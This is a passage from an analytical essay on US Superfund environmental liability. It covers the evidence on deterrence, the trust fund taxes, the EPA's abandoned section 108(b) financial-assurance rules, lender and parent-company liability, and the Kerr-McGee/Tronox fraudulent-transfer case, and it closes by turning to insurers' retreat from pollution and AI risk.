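
Cleaning up a site brings the same benefits whoever pays, so charging polluters has to be justified separately, for instance by showing that it made companies handle waste more carefully.

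Most of the waste at Superfund sites was there before the law could have influenced anyone. Acton estimated that about 48% of non-federal sites contained only waste from before 1981. At the other 52%, such waste made up about 41% of the volume. The total is

*0.48 + (0.52 × 0.41) ≈ 0.69*,

so roughly 70% of all liability could arise from acts before 1981. The 41% comes from only 15 sites, which makes the estimate rough. A similar calculation put 95% of the waste before 1987.

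Superfund may have contributed to the small amount of waste from after 1986, and Acton expected the vigilance it had prompted to keep the number of new sites low. But contamination can take decades to discover, and federal rules on handling hazardous waste became stricter over the same period. The list does not separate the effect of liability from that of those rules.

The federal law's effect on spills is hard to measure because it applies everywhere, which leaves no unaffected companies to compare, and the EPA's database of reported spills begins only in 1987, after the law passed. But many states passed their own versions of Superfund at different times, and only some of them imposed strict liability. *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (Alberini and Austin, 1998) therefore compares the number of chemical spills across states and years, allowing for the amount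 and type of manufacturing in each state.

The first results were discouraging for supporters of strict liability. It made no detectable difference to spills of halogenated solvents. In states with strict liability, small firms caused a disproportionate number of the spills of acids, ammonia and chlorine.

A simple comparison of states can mislead, however, because states with many spills have more reason to adopt strict liability. The law could then be associated with more spills even if it prevented some. In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin tried several statistical methods and found that strict liability reduced the seriousness of spills only when they explicitly modelled why states had adopted it. A revised version by Austin and Alberini (2001) found that spills became both less frequent and less severe, again only when adoption was modelled. This is moderate evidence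 for deterrence. The effect is plausible, but the finding depends on the model of how states choose their laws.

The finding on small firms fits Shavell's account of judgment-proof firms, but it has two possible explanations. Small firms may take less care, or larger companies may give them dangerous work to shield their own assets from liability. Alberini and Austin found evidence consistent with the second explanation and thought the practice was widespread. The number of small firms did not necessarily grow in states with strict liability, however, so existing small firms may have taken on riskier work. In either case, part of the risk moved to the firms least able to pay for any damage.

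These studies also tested deterrence where it should be fairly strong. A burst acid tank is obvious at once, and its owner is usually still in business. Waste that seeps from a landfill may go unnoticed for 30 years, and a manager who expects to have retired by then has less reason to worry about the bill.

### The case for and against retroactive liability

Critics regard Superfund as an expensive way to collect money for work that taxes could fund. They also think it is unfair, because many companies had disposed of their waste legally and the shareholders and employees who benefited from cheap disposal have often left. Some of the savings also went to customers through lower prices.

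Defenders reply that the people who created a problem should pay for it before taxpayers do. They also credit liability with changing how companies behave. Dixon and colleagues listed several possible benefits but did not try to measure them. Companies might produce less hazardous waste, recycle more of it and choose disposal sites more carefully. Buyers and lenders might inspect land before a sale and discover unknown contamination. Some owners might clean up voluntarily to stay out of the programme.

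Retroactive liability mainly raises money and encourages owners to deal with old contamination; it isn't needed to make disposal more careful. Acton estimated that ending it for legal disposal before 1981 would have cut private transaction costs by 20% to 55%. The range is wide because the government would still have had to argue about which disposal had been illegal. EPA site managers thought that at 35% of non-federal sites, the activities that caused the contamination were definitely or probably illegal at the time. The change would also have required the government to fund an extra $1.1bn to $1.3bn a year.

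Repeal would also have rewarded delay, because companies that had kept quiet would have escaped liability after those that cooperated with the EPA had already spent their money. The government could have avoided this by repaying the companies that cooperated, at a cost of up to $9.9bn for a 1981 cutoff. Acton warned that without repayment, companies facing a controversial new law might put off complying in case Congress changed its mind again.

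## Paying for sites with no solvent polluter: Superfund's taxes and its unused power to require security

Liability recovers nothing from a company that has dissolved or gone bankrupt. Congress included two remedies in Superfund. It taxed industry to fill a trust fund that would pay such companies' shares of cleanup costs, known as orphan shares, and in section 108(b) it directed the EPA to require whole classes of businesses to prove in advance that they could pay for a cleanup. The taxes lapsed for more than 26 years, and the EPA has never imposed that requirement on any industry.

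### Three taxes and a long gap

By 1995 three taxes financed the fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (2025). Refineries and importers paid 9.7 cents on each barrel of crude oil or imported petroleum products. Manufacturers paid between $0.22 and $4.87 a ton on 42 basic chemicals, and importers paid similar rates on products made from them. Congress picked those 42 because manufacturers make many other chemicals from them, so it could tax much of the industry with a short list. Corporations also paid 0.12% of their taxable income above $2m, whether or not they handled anything hazardous.

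The authority to collect all three taxes expired at the end of 1995, and the EPA had spent the last of the receipts by the end of fiscal year 2003. From then on, general revenue supplied most of the fund's yearly budget, so ordinary taxpayers, whom Congress had meant to spare, were paying for the orphan shares.

It is hard to say how much the lapse of the taxes slowed cleanups. The programme's real budget and the number of sites completed each year both fell after 2000, although the remaining sites may have been harder to clean up. In E&E News' *Superfund tax shortfall*, Stanislaus, a former EPA official, recalled "tremendous backlogs throughout the country" from the years without the tax. But Congress had always decided each year how much the EPA could spend from the fund. It could have replaced all the lost tax revenue with general revenue, but it chose not to keep the budget in line with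 inflation. The lapse probably made that choice easier, because cleanups now had to compete with everything else the government pays for.

### The taxes return and raise less than forecast

Congress revived the chemical tax in 2021 at double the old rates, and it now runs from $0.44 to $9.74 a ton. Collection began in July 2022 and will end in December 2031 unless Congress renews the tax. A 2022 law brought back the oil tax from January 2023, this time permanently, at 16.4 cents a barrel, adjusted yearly for inflation. Superfund's corporate income tax did not return, as Congress had repealed it in 2014.

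Congress also now lets the EPA spend the previous year's tax receipts without waiting for an appropriation, so the money is available even in a tight budget year.

The early forecasts were far too high. The table combines figures from the Congressional Research Service and the EPA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Appropriation Estimates for the Committee on Appropriations* (2026). Each year's money comes from taxes collected the year before.

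| Fiscal year in which the EPA could spend the money | Forecast | Received |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.55bn | $1.21bn |
| 2025 | $2.17bn | $1.46bn |
| 2026 | $1.59bn | $1.61bn |
| 2027 | $1.71bn | Not yet known |

Nearly all of the first shortfall came from taxes on chemicals, which raised $473m instead of the forecast $1.69bn. The oil tax raised $732m, against a forecast of $858m. Chemical revenue may have fallen short partly because the 2021 law extended the tax to imports containing a smaller proportion of the listed chemicals, and the composition of an imported product can be hard to establish. The 2026 forecast was accurate, but only because the Treasury had lowered it by then.

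Much of the new money has replaced general revenue. Before the taxes returned, Congress appropriated about $1.2bn a year from the trust fund. For fiscal year 2026 it appropriated $283m, and the tax receipts bring the programme's total to about $1.9bn. On these figures, the programme gets roughly $700m a year more than before, and general taxpayers pay roughly $900m less.

Bodine, who ran the EPA's waste office under President George W. Bush, was not worried by the shortfall, pointing out that the fund's uncommitted balance was due to grow from $5.5bn to $6bn during fiscal year 2025. But much of that balance is probably settlement money, which the EPA may spend only at the site each settlement covers. These "special accounts" held $3.7bn in late 2025, and more than half of the listed sites had none available. Some of those sites have solvent owners who do the work themselves, but the rest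 depend on taxes or appropriations.

Bodine's point applies more strongly to the tax money itself. The EPA carried about $1.2bn of unspent excise tax into fiscal year 2026, according to OpenOMB's *State and Tribal Assistance Grants and 3 other accounts*. Some delay in spending the money is normal, because cleanups take years to design and build. Still, in a year when only one non-federal site completed construction, a lack of cash was not the only thing holding up work.

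### What the taxes do to behaviour

Supporters see the taxes as a way to make polluters pay. A chemical company that may cause contamination contributes while it is solvent, in case it is bankrupt by the time a site needs cleaning up. Opponents reply that companies owe the tax whether or not they have released anything. A company that has contaminated a site may also pay more than the cost of the damage it did, because it owes the tax on top of its own liability.

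The opponents are right about incentives. Careful and careless refineries both pay 16.4 cents a barrel, so installing better valves or lining a pond doesn't lower a refinery's tax. Companies that refine less oil do pay less, but if oil costs $80 a barrel, the tax is about 0.2% of the price, too little to change how much anyone produces.

The taxpayers are also only loosely connected to the damage. Superfund does not cover petroleum spills, yet the oil tax supplied 62% of the receipts available in fiscal year 2025. Congress justified the tax on the grounds that petrochemicals, which come from crude oil, are a common source of contamination. That link makes the tax fairer than a charge on the general public, but a refinery owner with a clean record still has reason to object.

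Unlike the flat-fee state funds for fuel tanks, the Superfund taxes do not make companies less careful. A company that pays them remains liable for its own sites, and the EPA can sue it for whatever the fund spends there. The taxes therefore pay for orphan shares with little effect on deterrence. That is reasonable for old waste, which nobody can now prevent, but less satisfactory for sites that are still operating, the sites that section 108(b) targeted.

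### A deadline missed by 26 years

Section 108(b) requires the EPA to demand evidence of financial responsibility, such as insurance, a surety bond or a letter of credit, from classes of facilities that handle hazardous substances. The amount must be "consistent with the degree and duration of risk". Congress told the agency to name the first industries by December 1983, starting with the most dangerous, and barred it from issuing any rules before December 1985.

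The EPA named no industries for a quarter of a century. It began to study the question seriously only after an internal review of Superfund that started in 2003. In March 2008 the Sierra Club and three other environmental groups sued, and a federal court in California ordered the agency to publish its list. In July 2009 the EPA chose hardrock mining, which covers metals such as gold, copper and uranium, and some other minerals, but not coal. Six months later it added chemical manufacturing, petroleum and coal products, and electric power as candidates.

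No rule followed, so environmental groups sued again in August 2014. They and the EPA agreed on a timetable, which the federal appeals court in Washington made binding in a January 2016 order. The agency had to propose a mining rule by December 2016 and make a final decision a year later. The court stressed that the EPA could still decide not to adopt a rule.

### The 2017 proposal for mines

The EPA published its proposal on 11 January 2017, nine days before Donald Trump took office. It would have applied to 221 mines and processing plants with 121 parent companies. EPA's *Financial Responsibility Requirements Under CERCLA 108(b) for Classes of Facilities* (2017) set out a formula with three parts:

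- the cost of cleanup, built up from 12 kinds of work such as controlling pollution from an open pit or treating water for decades, and then adjusted for overheads and local prices;
- an allowance for damage to natural resources, which the EPA calculated by applying a multiplier;
- a fixed sum for public health studies.

A mine could have reduced the amount of security it had to provide by showing that it used safer practices. If its permit already required it to control pollution from a waste pile, and a bond backed that duty, it would not have needed new security for the same work. Unlike the Superfund taxes, this would have rewarded care directly, as a risk-based insurance premium does.

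The EPA considered two versions. One required every company to obtain security from a third party or pay into a trust fund. The other let companies with a credit rating of A− or better rely entirely on their own promise to pay, and let those rated BBB or BBB+ do so for half the amount.

| EPA estimate | No self-insurance | Self-insurance for highly rated companies |
|---|---|---|
| Amount backed by third parties | $7.1bn | $4.9bn |
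| Yearly cost to mining companies | $171m | $111m |
| Yearly cost to society | $44m | $30m |
| Saving to taxpayers over 34 years | $527m | $511m |

The cost to society is smaller than the cost to the mines because most of what the mines would spend goes to banks, insurers and other providers of capital. The EPA treated that money as a transfer and counted only fees, commissions and paperwork as a cost to society.

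In these estimates, self-insurance cuts the industry's costs by a third and adds only $16m to taxpayers' expected costs. But these figures depend on credit ratings giving good warning of failure, and Dow Corning went from an AA rating to bankruptcy in about a year.

The estimates were also rough. The EPA had detailed data for only 49 of the 221 sites and scaled up from those. It multiplied one processing plant's $76m figure by 33 to cover all such plants, so more than a third of the $7.1bn was extrapolated from one plant. It also assumed that banks and insurers would sell all the cover the mines needed.

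### Why the EPA dropped the rule

EPA received more than 11,000 comments on the proposed rule. Mining companies and state agencies opposed it, as did the Bureau of Land Management and the Forest Service, which oversee mines on public land. EPA's *Financial Responsibility Requirements Under CERCLA Section 108(b) for Classes of Facilities* (2018) accepted the opponents' main argument that modern permits had made mines safer, that state and federal bonds already covered much of the remaining cost, and that little was left for Superfund to pay. EPA also feared that a federal rule would override the states' own bonding requirements.

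The insurance industry also objected to Superfund's rule allowing claimants to seek payment directly from whoever provides the security. Financial companies told the EPA that this conflicted with normal commercial practice and would deter them from offering cover.

The agency supported its decision by arguing that mining companies would have paid $111m to $171m a year, while taxpayers would have saved only $15m to $15.5m a year (the $511m to $527m spread over 34 years). Environmental groups objected that the true cost to society was $30m to $44m. That is a fair correction, since the rest of the companies' payments would have been transfers. But the saving to taxpayers is also a transfer, so the correction does not settle whether the rule was worthwhile. The real benefits would have been less contamination and faster cleanups, and the EPA had not quantified either.

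The $15m figure also depends on the assumption that mine owners would default on 7.5% of what they owed. The EPA took this rate from general data on how often firms close, and called it high because it treats every company that closes as paying nothing. The environmental groups argued that hardrock mining has more bankruptcies than most industries. If the default rate were twice as high, the saving would be about $30m a year.

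### How small was the risk?

The best evidence for the EPA's position is that the vast majority of Superfund's spending on releases at hardrock mines and plants went on contamination from older operations. Superfund had paid $4bn of the $12.9bn spent on these releases, and the agency found only a "handful" of sites where it had paid for cleanup despite modern regulation. When it re-examined the case studies behind its own proposal, it found that some of the sites predated modern rules, private money had cleaned up many others, and states had since changed the rules that had allowed several of the spills. The formula had relied partly on the cost of cleaning up historic sites, but an estimate of what today's mines will cost should not treat them like mines from the 1950s.

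But a short record of low costs is weak evidence about pollution that takes decades to appear. Commenters dated modern mining regulation to the mid-1990s, so the oldest mines that had operated entirely under it were little more than 20 years old. Many had not closed, and a mine's owner is most likely to default after the ore runs out and the income stops. The EPA's analysis ran to 2055 because some of the mines would still be working then.

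The bonds need the same scrutiny. The agency reviewed in depth the mining programmes of five states, which together had about 35% of hardrock mines. For many other states it relied on material from the National Mining Association, a trade group. It placed most weight on what the rules required. Boyd had found many mining bonds too small, and the later experience of coal companies showed that a bond can be worth little when the operator is its only backer. States had tightened their hardrock rules since Boyd wrote, partly in response to bankruptcies, but it will not be clear whether they did enough until mines close.

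The 2017 estimate is awkward for the EPA too. The agency calculated the $7.1bn after giving mines full credit for safer practices that it found in enforceable, bonded commitments, so the sum was meant to be what those commitments left uncovered. The estimate may well have been too high because the formula relied on old sites, but the EPA did not replace it with a better one.

The EPA also defined risk narrowly, as the likelihood that Superfund would have to pay for a cleanup. The trust fund's tax money cannot pay for damage to natural resources. If a bankrupt mine ruins a fishery and nobody compensates the public, that part of the loss costs the fund nothing, so it barely affects the EPA's assessment of risk. The proposed security would have covered it. The agency answered that modern rules on discharges and land restoration deal with most such damage.

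The EPA's least convincing argument was that mining companies already had good reason to be careful, partly because Superfund would hold them liable. That is true of a large, diversified company but much less true of one with a single mine and few other assets, and Congress had written section 108(b) because such companies might be unable to pay.

The evidence supports the EPA's claim that modern mines had so far cost Superfund little, but it is a weak basis for predicting what they will cost when they close.

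### The court's ruling and three more industries

Six environmental groups challenged the decision, and the D.C. Circuit rejected their case in July 2019 in *Idaho Conservation League v. Wheeler*. The case was largely about the word "risk", which appears three times in section 108(b). Congress wrote "risk of injury" when it told the EPA which industries to put first, and everyone agreed that this meant harm to health and the environment. Elsewhere it wrote only "risk", and its instructions on setting the amount of security mention only financial matters, such as payments by the fund and by insurers. The court found the word ambiguous and accepted the EPA's reading, under which only the financial risk of cleanup counts.

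The groups also argued that Congress had said the EPA "shall" issue requirements. The judges replied that Congress had not specified which industries, so the agency could decline to regulate any particular one. The court also deferred to the EPA's judgment that the few mines with inadequate bonds did not justify a rule for the whole industry. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Wasn’t Required to Issue Hardrock Mining Rule* (2019) reported that Amanda Goodin, a lawyer for the groups, said the agency had ignored "significant" contamination risks.

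The ruling is weak evidence that the risk was small, because the judges asked only whether the EPA's view was reasonable. They applied *Chevron* deference to the meaning of "risk", a doctrine under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024 but left earlier decisions based on it in force.

In December 2020, four years before the court's final deadline, the EPA decided against requiring security from the other three industries: electric power, petroleum and coal products, and chemical manufacturing. The EPA's *Financial Responsibility Requirements Under CERCLA Section 108(b) for Facilities* (2020) used the same definition of risk and reached the same conclusion, that plants operating under modern rules were unlikely to need cleanups at Superfund's expense. It also cited a 1980 Senate report, which said that operators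 already posting security under hazardous waste law should not have to post it again for the same dangers.

The EPA can still demand financial assurance from an individual company as part of a cleanup. By then the contamination has usually happened, and the company may already be short of money.

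## Lenders, parent companies and spin-offs: reaching beyond the polluter's own assets

When a polluter cannot pay and has posted no security, the government may still be able to collect from a richer bank that lent to it or parent company that owns it. In terms of Shavell's model, making the bank or parent liable raises the assets *A* that a spill puts at risk, and gives them more reason to use their influence over the polluter to prevent one. But the bank may respond by refusing to lend, and the parent by moving its assets out of reach. In the 1990s Congress narrowed Superfund's liability for lenders, and the Supreme Court narrowed it for parents. Economists have used both changes to measure how much that liability had restrained pollution.

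### Lenders and the "capacity to influence" test

A bank that lends against a factory usually takes a security interest, a right to seize and sell the property if the borrower defaults. Superfund makes owners liable, and a security interest can look like ownership. Congress therefore exempted anyone who holds "indicia of ownership primarily to protect his security interest" and does not participate in managing the site, but it did not define participation. In 1985 a federal court in Pennsylvania decided that a lender kept the exemption as long as it stayed out of day-to-day operations, even if it had a say in the borrower's finances.

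The Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Fleet Factors Corp* (1990) set a much stricter test for Alabama, Florida and Georgia. Fleet, a finance company, had advanced money to a Georgia cloth printer against the printer's unpaid invoices and held a security interest in the plant. The printer stopped work in February 1981. According to the government, Fleet then controlled access to the plant, set prices for surplus stock and decided when to lay off staff. It later had contractors auction the equipment and remove what did not sell. In January 1984 the EPA found 700 drums of toxic chemicals and 44 truckloads of material containing asbestos, and it spent nearly $400,000 dealing with them.

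The trial judge had applied the Pennsylvania test and still thought the case should go to trial because of the government's allegations about Fleet's contractors. The appeals judges agreed that it should, but replaced the test. A lender would now be liable if its role in the borrower's finances suggested that it "could affect hazardous waste disposal decisions if it so chose", even if it had never done so.

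The judges expected lenders to inspect a borrower's waste systems before lending and to charge more if they were poor, much as insurers price by risk. They dismissed the worry that lenders would instead avoid involvement in borrowers' affairs. Yet the ruling gave lenders some reason to do that. They could monitor a borrower without becoming liable, but a lender with enough power to act on what it found might also have the "capacity to influence" that made it liable.

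A lender's potential liability also had little to do with the size of its loan. Cleanups averaged tens of millions of dollars, so a bank with a $1m mortgage could lose many times what it had lent. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Kelley v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1994), bankers cited survey data showing that lenders had cut back on loans to certain kinds of borrower and against certain kinds of property. Some lenders reportedly abandoned their collateral because they feared foreclosing on it. This is good evidence that lenders were alarmed, but it came from the American Bankers Association, which wanted the exemption widened, so it is a less reliable guide to how much credit disappeared.

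The EPA tried to reassure lenders with a rule in 1992. The federal government shared their concern because it had become a large secured creditor after taking over failed savings banks. The rule let lenders inspect sites, insist that borrowers obey environmental law, and foreclose if they then tried to sell the property, all without becoming liable for cleanup. Michigan and the Chemical Manufacturers Association challenged the rule because they wanted to keep the right to sue lenders for cleanup costs. In 1994 the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule 2–1, holding that Congress had left questions of liability to the courts, not to EPA regulation.

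Congress then settled the matter in a 1996 appropriations act (Buzbee 1996). Under the Act, a lender participates in management only if it takes control of decisions about environmental compliance or runs the site much as a manager would. Being able to influence the borrower is not enough. A lender may write environmental conditions into a loan, inspect the site and require the borrower to deal with a leak without becoming liable. The protection covers only Superfund and the main federal law on hazardous waste, and Shearman & Sterling (1996), a law firm, warned clients that states could still hold lenders liable. At least one bill on AI liability would also exempt passive lenders.

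### What the 1996 Act gave up

The Act removed the legal risk to lenders of monitoring a borrower, but also much of their financial reason to do it. Economic theory does not settle which effect should matter more. Suppose a firm will earn $10m if nothing goes wrong and will go bankrupt after a spill. If its bank charges an extra $3m in interest to cover the risk of being held liable, the firm has only $7m to lose from a spill, and therefore less reason to prevent one. Pitchford's 1995 model follows this logic. In other models, lenders can bargain for safer practices, so lender liability reduces pollution.

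*Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon 2021) tested the two theories by comparing plants in the Eleventh Circuit, where lenders had been most exposed, with plants elsewhere, before and after the Act. On-site pollution at the Eleventh Circuit plants rose by 13.7% relative to the others, and they became 17.5% more likely to break an environmental rule at least once. Pollution increased more at firms with heavy debts or close to bankruptcy, where lenders have the most power and the most reason to use it. Smokestack pollution, which Superfund liability does not cover, did not change, so a general boom in the region is unlikely to explain the increase.

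Firms also spent less on preventing pollution. A later version, *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (2026), reports that investment in abatement fell by 14.7%. The 2021 version reported a fall of about 37% in abatement that involved changing the production process, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

The gain from easier credit seems to have been small. If lenders' fear of liability had kept credit from sound firms, those firms should have expanded once Congress removed that fear. Bellon found about 2% more jobs but no increase in production or wages, and the 2026 version of the paper calls the effects on both output and employment small. It did find that lenders facing more liability offered worse terms, so the stricter rule cost borrowers something. Credit may also have mattered more to small businesses and property developers than to the factories in the study.

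However, a higher interest rate does not necessarily make a borrower pollute less. In *Priced Only When It Hurts*, Ongena, Qui and colleagues (2026) found that banks largely ignored pollution risk when they had plenty of capital. Once a bank became subject to regulators' stress tests, it charged polluting borrowers more, by about as much as it would for a credit rating one or two notches lower, but the borrowers' emissions did not fall. The Eleventh Circuit's argument works only if lenders go beyond a surcharge, either by offering better terms to borrowers who improve or by making improvement a condition of the loan.

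This evidence suggests that the 1996 Act removed a useful check on pollution and did little to increase output. But the evidence comes mainly from one study of one group of states.

### Parent companies after *Bestfoods*

A parent company is not normally liable for its subsidiary's debts. Courts make an exception, known as piercing the corporate veil, when the parent has abused this protection, for example by using the subsidiary to commit fraud. Limited liability is justified on the grounds that it lets people buy shares without watching the managers closely or risking the rest of their savings. This justification is weaker for a parent company, which already supervises its subsidiary and may have set it up to hold the risk.

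Superfund imposes liability on owners and operators but does not mention parent companies. Dent (1991), in *Limited Liability in Environmental Law*, thought the omission was deliberate, because Congress had expressly covered controlling persons in securities law and in one narrow part of Superfund. A practical objection to always holding parents liable was that a large company might then hesitate to buy a contaminated plant through a well-funded subsidiary and clean it up.

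By the 1990s federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent counted as an operator. Some held it liable if it could control the subsidiary, and others if it actually did. A third group required grounds for piercing the corporate veil. In June 1998 the Supreme Court unanimously settled the question in *United States v. Bestfoods*. Hopkins (1999) explains that the ruling left courts two ways to reach a parent. They can pierce the veil, or find that the parent's own agents ran the polluting plant on the parent's behalf. Operating a plant in this sense means managing its pollution-related work, such as waste disposal or compliance with environmental rules.

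A parent can therefore appoint a subsidiary's directors, supervise its finances and approve its spending without becoming liable. It may become liable if it sends its own engineers to take over the subsidiary's waste disposal, but probably not if it only refuses to pay for better equipment. This creates an awkward incentive, similar to the one the appeals court created for Shell in the Arvin case.

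#### A natural experiment

*Bestfoods* changed the law only in the parts of the country where courts had used one of the broader tests. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference to measure how parents' liability affects pollution. About half the plants in their data were in regions where the ruling gave parents more protection. The rest were in regions where courts already required grounds for piercing the veil, so little changed for them.

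The judgment-proof problem gives a reason to expect parent liability to affect spending on precautions. Suppose a subsidiary has $10m in assets and a 10% chance of causing a $100m cleanup, and $2m of new equipment would halve that chance. If the parent is liable for whatever the subsidiary cannot pay, the equipment saves the group an expected $5m, so it is worth buying. If the group can lose only the subsidiary's $10m, the expected saving is $500,000, which is less than the equipment costs.

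Akey and Appel studied plants belonging to 6,953 parent companies between 1994 and 2003, using the amounts of each toxic chemical that plants must report to the EPA. They focused on ground pollution, such as waste put in landfills, because Superfund mostly deals with that. They mainly compared plants with the same parent in different regions, so a change in the parent's overall fortunes should not distort the comparison.

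| Plants | Change in ground pollution after *Bestfoods* |
|---|---|
| All subsidiaries | Up 5% to 9% |
| Subsidiaries of publicly traded companies | Up about 17% |
| Subsidiaries slow to pay their suppliers | Up about 9% |
| Subsidiaries with better payment records | No increase |
| Plants with no parent company | No change |

The last two rows help rule out other explanations for the rise in pollution. A parent's liability matters only if the subsidiary cannot pay, so the effect should be concentrated in financially weak subsidiaries, and it was. Independent plants have no parent to protect, but anything else driving up pollution in those regions should have affected them too.

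Plants polluted more without noticeably raising output or employment. They became 15% to 17% less likely to change their production processes to reduce pollution, for example by modifying equipment, but cheaper measures such as better maintenance schedules and record-keeping did not decline. This pattern fits a parent that saves on investment, the kind of decision it can safely make under *Bestfoods*.

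Shareholders seem to have expected the ruling to be valuable. Companies with many plants in the affected regions gained about 1% in value, relative to others, around the time the Supreme Court heard the case. Their share prices did not move in response to the decision itself, perhaps because the hearing had made the outcome clear. The subsidiaries became financially weaker. The proportion with credit scores signalling a high risk of late payment rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3%. The number that closed did not clearly increase.

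The study measures pounds of chemicals put in the ground, as reported by the plants themselves. Much of this may be legal and well contained, so a 9% rise in pollution need not mean 9% more damage. Strong and weak subsidiaries also differed in other ways before the ruling, so comparisons between them are less reliable than the overall result.

Classifying the courts takes some judgment too. Hopkins counts the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, among those that favoured broad liability, but Akey and Appel do not. Their result holds when they leave out any one circuit, so this disagreement does not undermine it. Bellon's study is more vulnerable because the Eleventh Circuit had a broad rule for parents as well as lenders, so *Bestfoods* may explain part of the rise in pollution there after 1998.

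Even so, this is stronger evidence that Superfund liability deters pollution than Alberini and Austin's comparisons of state laws, because the change came from a court in Washington and not from the states. The parents of shaky subsidiaries were the ones that cut back on prevention, which suggests that they had been paying for it partly because they might have to pay for a cleanup.

### Moving dangerous work into small companies

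*Bestfoods* protected corporate structures that mostly existed already, but a company can also create a new structure to avoid liability. Ringleb and Wiggins argued that firms facing the possibility of very large claims would hand off the riskiest stages of production to separate small companies with few assets. Their estimate that the desire to avoid liability explained a 20% rise in the number of small corporations is the best-known attempt to show how common the practice is.

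There are sound theoretical reasons to expect firms to shield their assets, but the 20% estimate is too uncertain to rely on. The estimate relies on inferring a motive from the number of small firms in hazardous industries, and those industries may have differed from safer ones in other ways, such as new technology that made small plants more efficient. The study period also ended in 1980, the year Congress passed Superfund, so the study cannot show how firms responded to that law. And a count of firms will miss risky work that moves to small firms that already exist, as Alberini and Austin's results suggest it may.

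### Kerr-McGee and Tronox

One company's records give clearer evidence of motive. Kerr-McGee began as an oil and gas explorer in 1929 and later mined uranium on the Navajo Nation, treated wood with creosote and made a chemical used in rocket fuel. By 2005 it had only two businesses left. Oil and gas made an operating profit of about $1.8bn that year, and titanium dioxide, a white pigment, made $106m. Kerr-McGee was also responsible for more than 2,700 contaminated sites in 47 states, which cost more than $160m a year on average to clean up, well above the pigment business's profit. These figures come from *Tronox Incorporated v. Kerr McGee Corporation* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York, 2013).

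In 2000, Kerr-McGee's bankers at Lehman Brothers began presenting plans to separate the two businesses. The old liabilities were driving away buyers. Anadarko, a larger oil company, considered buying Kerr-McGee in 2002 but decided against it after concluding that cleanups used up most of Kerr-McGee's spare cash and would continue for at least 30 years. Kerr-McGee's lawyers advised that a spin-off would free the company of these liabilities.

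The separation took place in stages:

1. At the end of 2002, Kerr-McGee moved its oil and gas subsidiaries into a new holding company. The old company kept the chemical business and the liabilities of every discontinued business that Kerr-McGee had run over the previous 75 years. Because the group still published a single set of accounts, outsiders could see little of this.
2. In 2005 the group created Tronox to hold the old company, and in 2006 it spun Tronox off completely.
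3. A few months later, Anadarko bought the oil and gas business for $18bn.
4. In January 2009, Tronox filed for bankruptcy.

As part of Tronox's reorganisation, a trust took over its claims against Kerr-McGee, by then part of Anadarko. The trust acted for the people and governments with pollution claims, including the United States, 11 states and the Navajo Nation. It argued that the spin-off was a fraudulent transfer, one that puts a debtor's assets beyond its creditors' reach.

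Kerr-McGee replied that it had sound business reasons. It argued that investors had undervalued its shares because oil analysts did not understand chemicals, and that managers at the chemical business believed the business could survive alone. After a 34-day trial, Judge Allan Gropper accepted that there were good commercial reasons to separate the businesses, but found that escaping the old liabilities had been central to the plan. In December 2013 he ruled that Kerr-McGee had intended to "hinder and delay" its creditors and had left Tronox insolvent without paying reasonable value for what it took. He put the damages at between $5.15bn and $14.2bn, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

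The parties settled in April 2014 for $5.15bn, the bottom of that range. About $4.4bn was for cleanup and other environmental claims, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Announces $5.15 Billion Settlement of Litigation Against Subsidiaries of Anadarko*. It was the largest environmental recovery in the department's history. About $985m was for cleaning up around 50 abandoned uranium mines in and around the Navajo Nation, and $1.1bn was for a former chemical plant in Nevada that had polluted Lake Mead. The settlement also protected Anadarko from other polluters' claims for contribution at more than 4,000 sites (Law360, 2014). According to the EPA, a court approved the settlement that November, and Anadarko paid the full amount with interest after it took effect in January 2015.

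### What fraudulent-transfer law can and cannot undo

Creditors can challenge a transfer by proving that the debtor meant to hinder, delay or defraud them. They can also challenge it without proving bad intent, if they show that the debtor gave up assets for less than reasonable value and that this left it insolvent or with too little capital. Gropper found against Kerr-McGee on both grounds.

The remedy can be large. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Tronox Inc. v. Anadarko Petroleum Corp* notes that, in an earlier ruling, the court refused to cap the recovery at the amount Tronox's creditors were still owed. Without such a claim, creditors have to share whatever the bankrupt company has left. Akey and Appel point out that the EPA recovered only a fraction of each of its claims against Lyondell ($4.8bn), Asarco ($3.6bn) and Chemtura ($2.1bn) after the companies filed for bankruptcy.

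But the Tronox case was unusual in several ways. The oil and gas business was intact, valuable and owned by a company that could pay. If Kerr-McGee had distributed the money to thousands of shareholders, creditors would have found it much harder to recover. Kerr-McGee had also left a long written record of its aims.

Time limits are a more serious obstacle for pollution claims. Federal bankruptcy law generally allows challenges to transfers made within two years before the bankruptcy, and most state laws allow about four. Kerr-McGee had moved its oil and gas business just over six years before Tronox went bankrupt, and the claim succeeded because the judge treated the 2002 transfer and the later spin-off as one scheme. A company that separates its assets 20 years before anyone discovers the contamination will usually be safe from such claims.

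The law also does little about a company that never had enough assets. If a parent sets up a subsidiary with $1m to run a dangerous plant, the subsidiary has transferred nothing, so its creditors have nothing to reclaim. The law also doesn't easily reach a solvent company that sells its liabilities, as when an oil producer sells old wells to a financially weak buyer. Courts might still pierce the corporate veil in some of these cases, but underfunding alone is rarely enough.

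The Tronox ruling may deter some later spin-offs, but the law firm Quinn Emanuel noted that the case settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Patriot Coal, which its parent spun off in 2007 with heavy obligations, also went bankrupt. Even a successful lawsuit is slow. The money for Kerr-McGee's sites arrived six years after Tronox's bankruptcy and about nine years after the spin-off.

Investors who held about $2bn of Kerr-McGee's bonds had better protection. The bond terms prevented the old company from disposing of substantial assets unless it transferred substantially all of them and the recipient took over the debt. People living near a creosote plant had no chance to negotiate such a term, but a regulator could protect them by requiring a company to obtain approval or post security before it moves its assets away from its liabilities.

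## Insurers' withdrawal from pollution risk, and from AI risk

Requiring a company to buy insurance works only if insurers are willing to sell it. In the mid-1980s, about five years after Congress passed Superfund, American insurers removed coverage for almost all pollution from their standard business policies. Since 2025, many of them have been preparing to do the same for AI.

### How old policies came to cover Superfund claims

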